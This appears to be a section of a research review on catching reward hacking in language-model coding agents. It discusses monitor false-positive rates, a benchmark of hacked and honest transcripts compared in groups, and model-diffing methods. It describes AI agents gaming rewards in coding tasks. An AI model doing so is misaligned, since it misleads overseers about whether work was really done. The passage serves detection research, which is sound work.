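No one appears to have published a false-positive rate for disagreement among language models trained on the same reward. The monitors in *RH-Detect* and *EvilGenie* judge one piece of work at a time, so their error rates don't measure how often several sound models would behave differently enough to cause alarm.

The most closely related experiment is in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, by Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026). They created 517 realistic coding transcripts, 249 of them without reward hacking, and asked language models to find the hacks in single transcripts or in groups of up to ten. The best model's F1 score, averaged over hacked and honest transcripts, rose from 45% to 63% when it could compare transcripts.

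When comparing transcripts in a group, all the models got better at identifying the type of hack as the share of honest transcripts rose from 25% to 90%. This fits the idea that disagreement is most useful when some policies in a group have not learned the hack.

Deshpande and colleagues report that the models unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the honest transcripts. This is encouraging, but a single model probably flags more, since a unanimous flag requires every model to make the same mistake. Also, an AI wrote the transcripts on request, and the models were not policies trained on one reward.

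Other researchers use "model diffing" to find out how two language models differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that gives both models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. Another language model lists the differences between their answers, and a program groups similar differences and summarises each group. Designers could use this to find disagreements they had not thought to look for, but they would still have to decide which ones matter.

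Some methods instead compare the models' internal activity, and these can report differences that don't exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can change how a model represents a feature it already had, so the comparison may wrongly list that feature as new. The review recommends treating such findings as hypotheses that need further testing.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports false-positive rates for methods of this kind, but it counts a false positive when a method finds no internal feature that can be shown to cause the fine-tuned model's new behaviour. Most researchers would call that a missed case. By the paper's definition, its own method had a rate of 0% across ten fine-tuned models, and three other methods had rates of 40% to 60%.

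The paper's other check is closer to what designers need. It applied the method to models with no meaningful difference between them, and the pattern that normally signals a real difference did not appear. A similar check for groups of policies would run the test on many groups trained on sound rewards and count how often it raised a false alarm.
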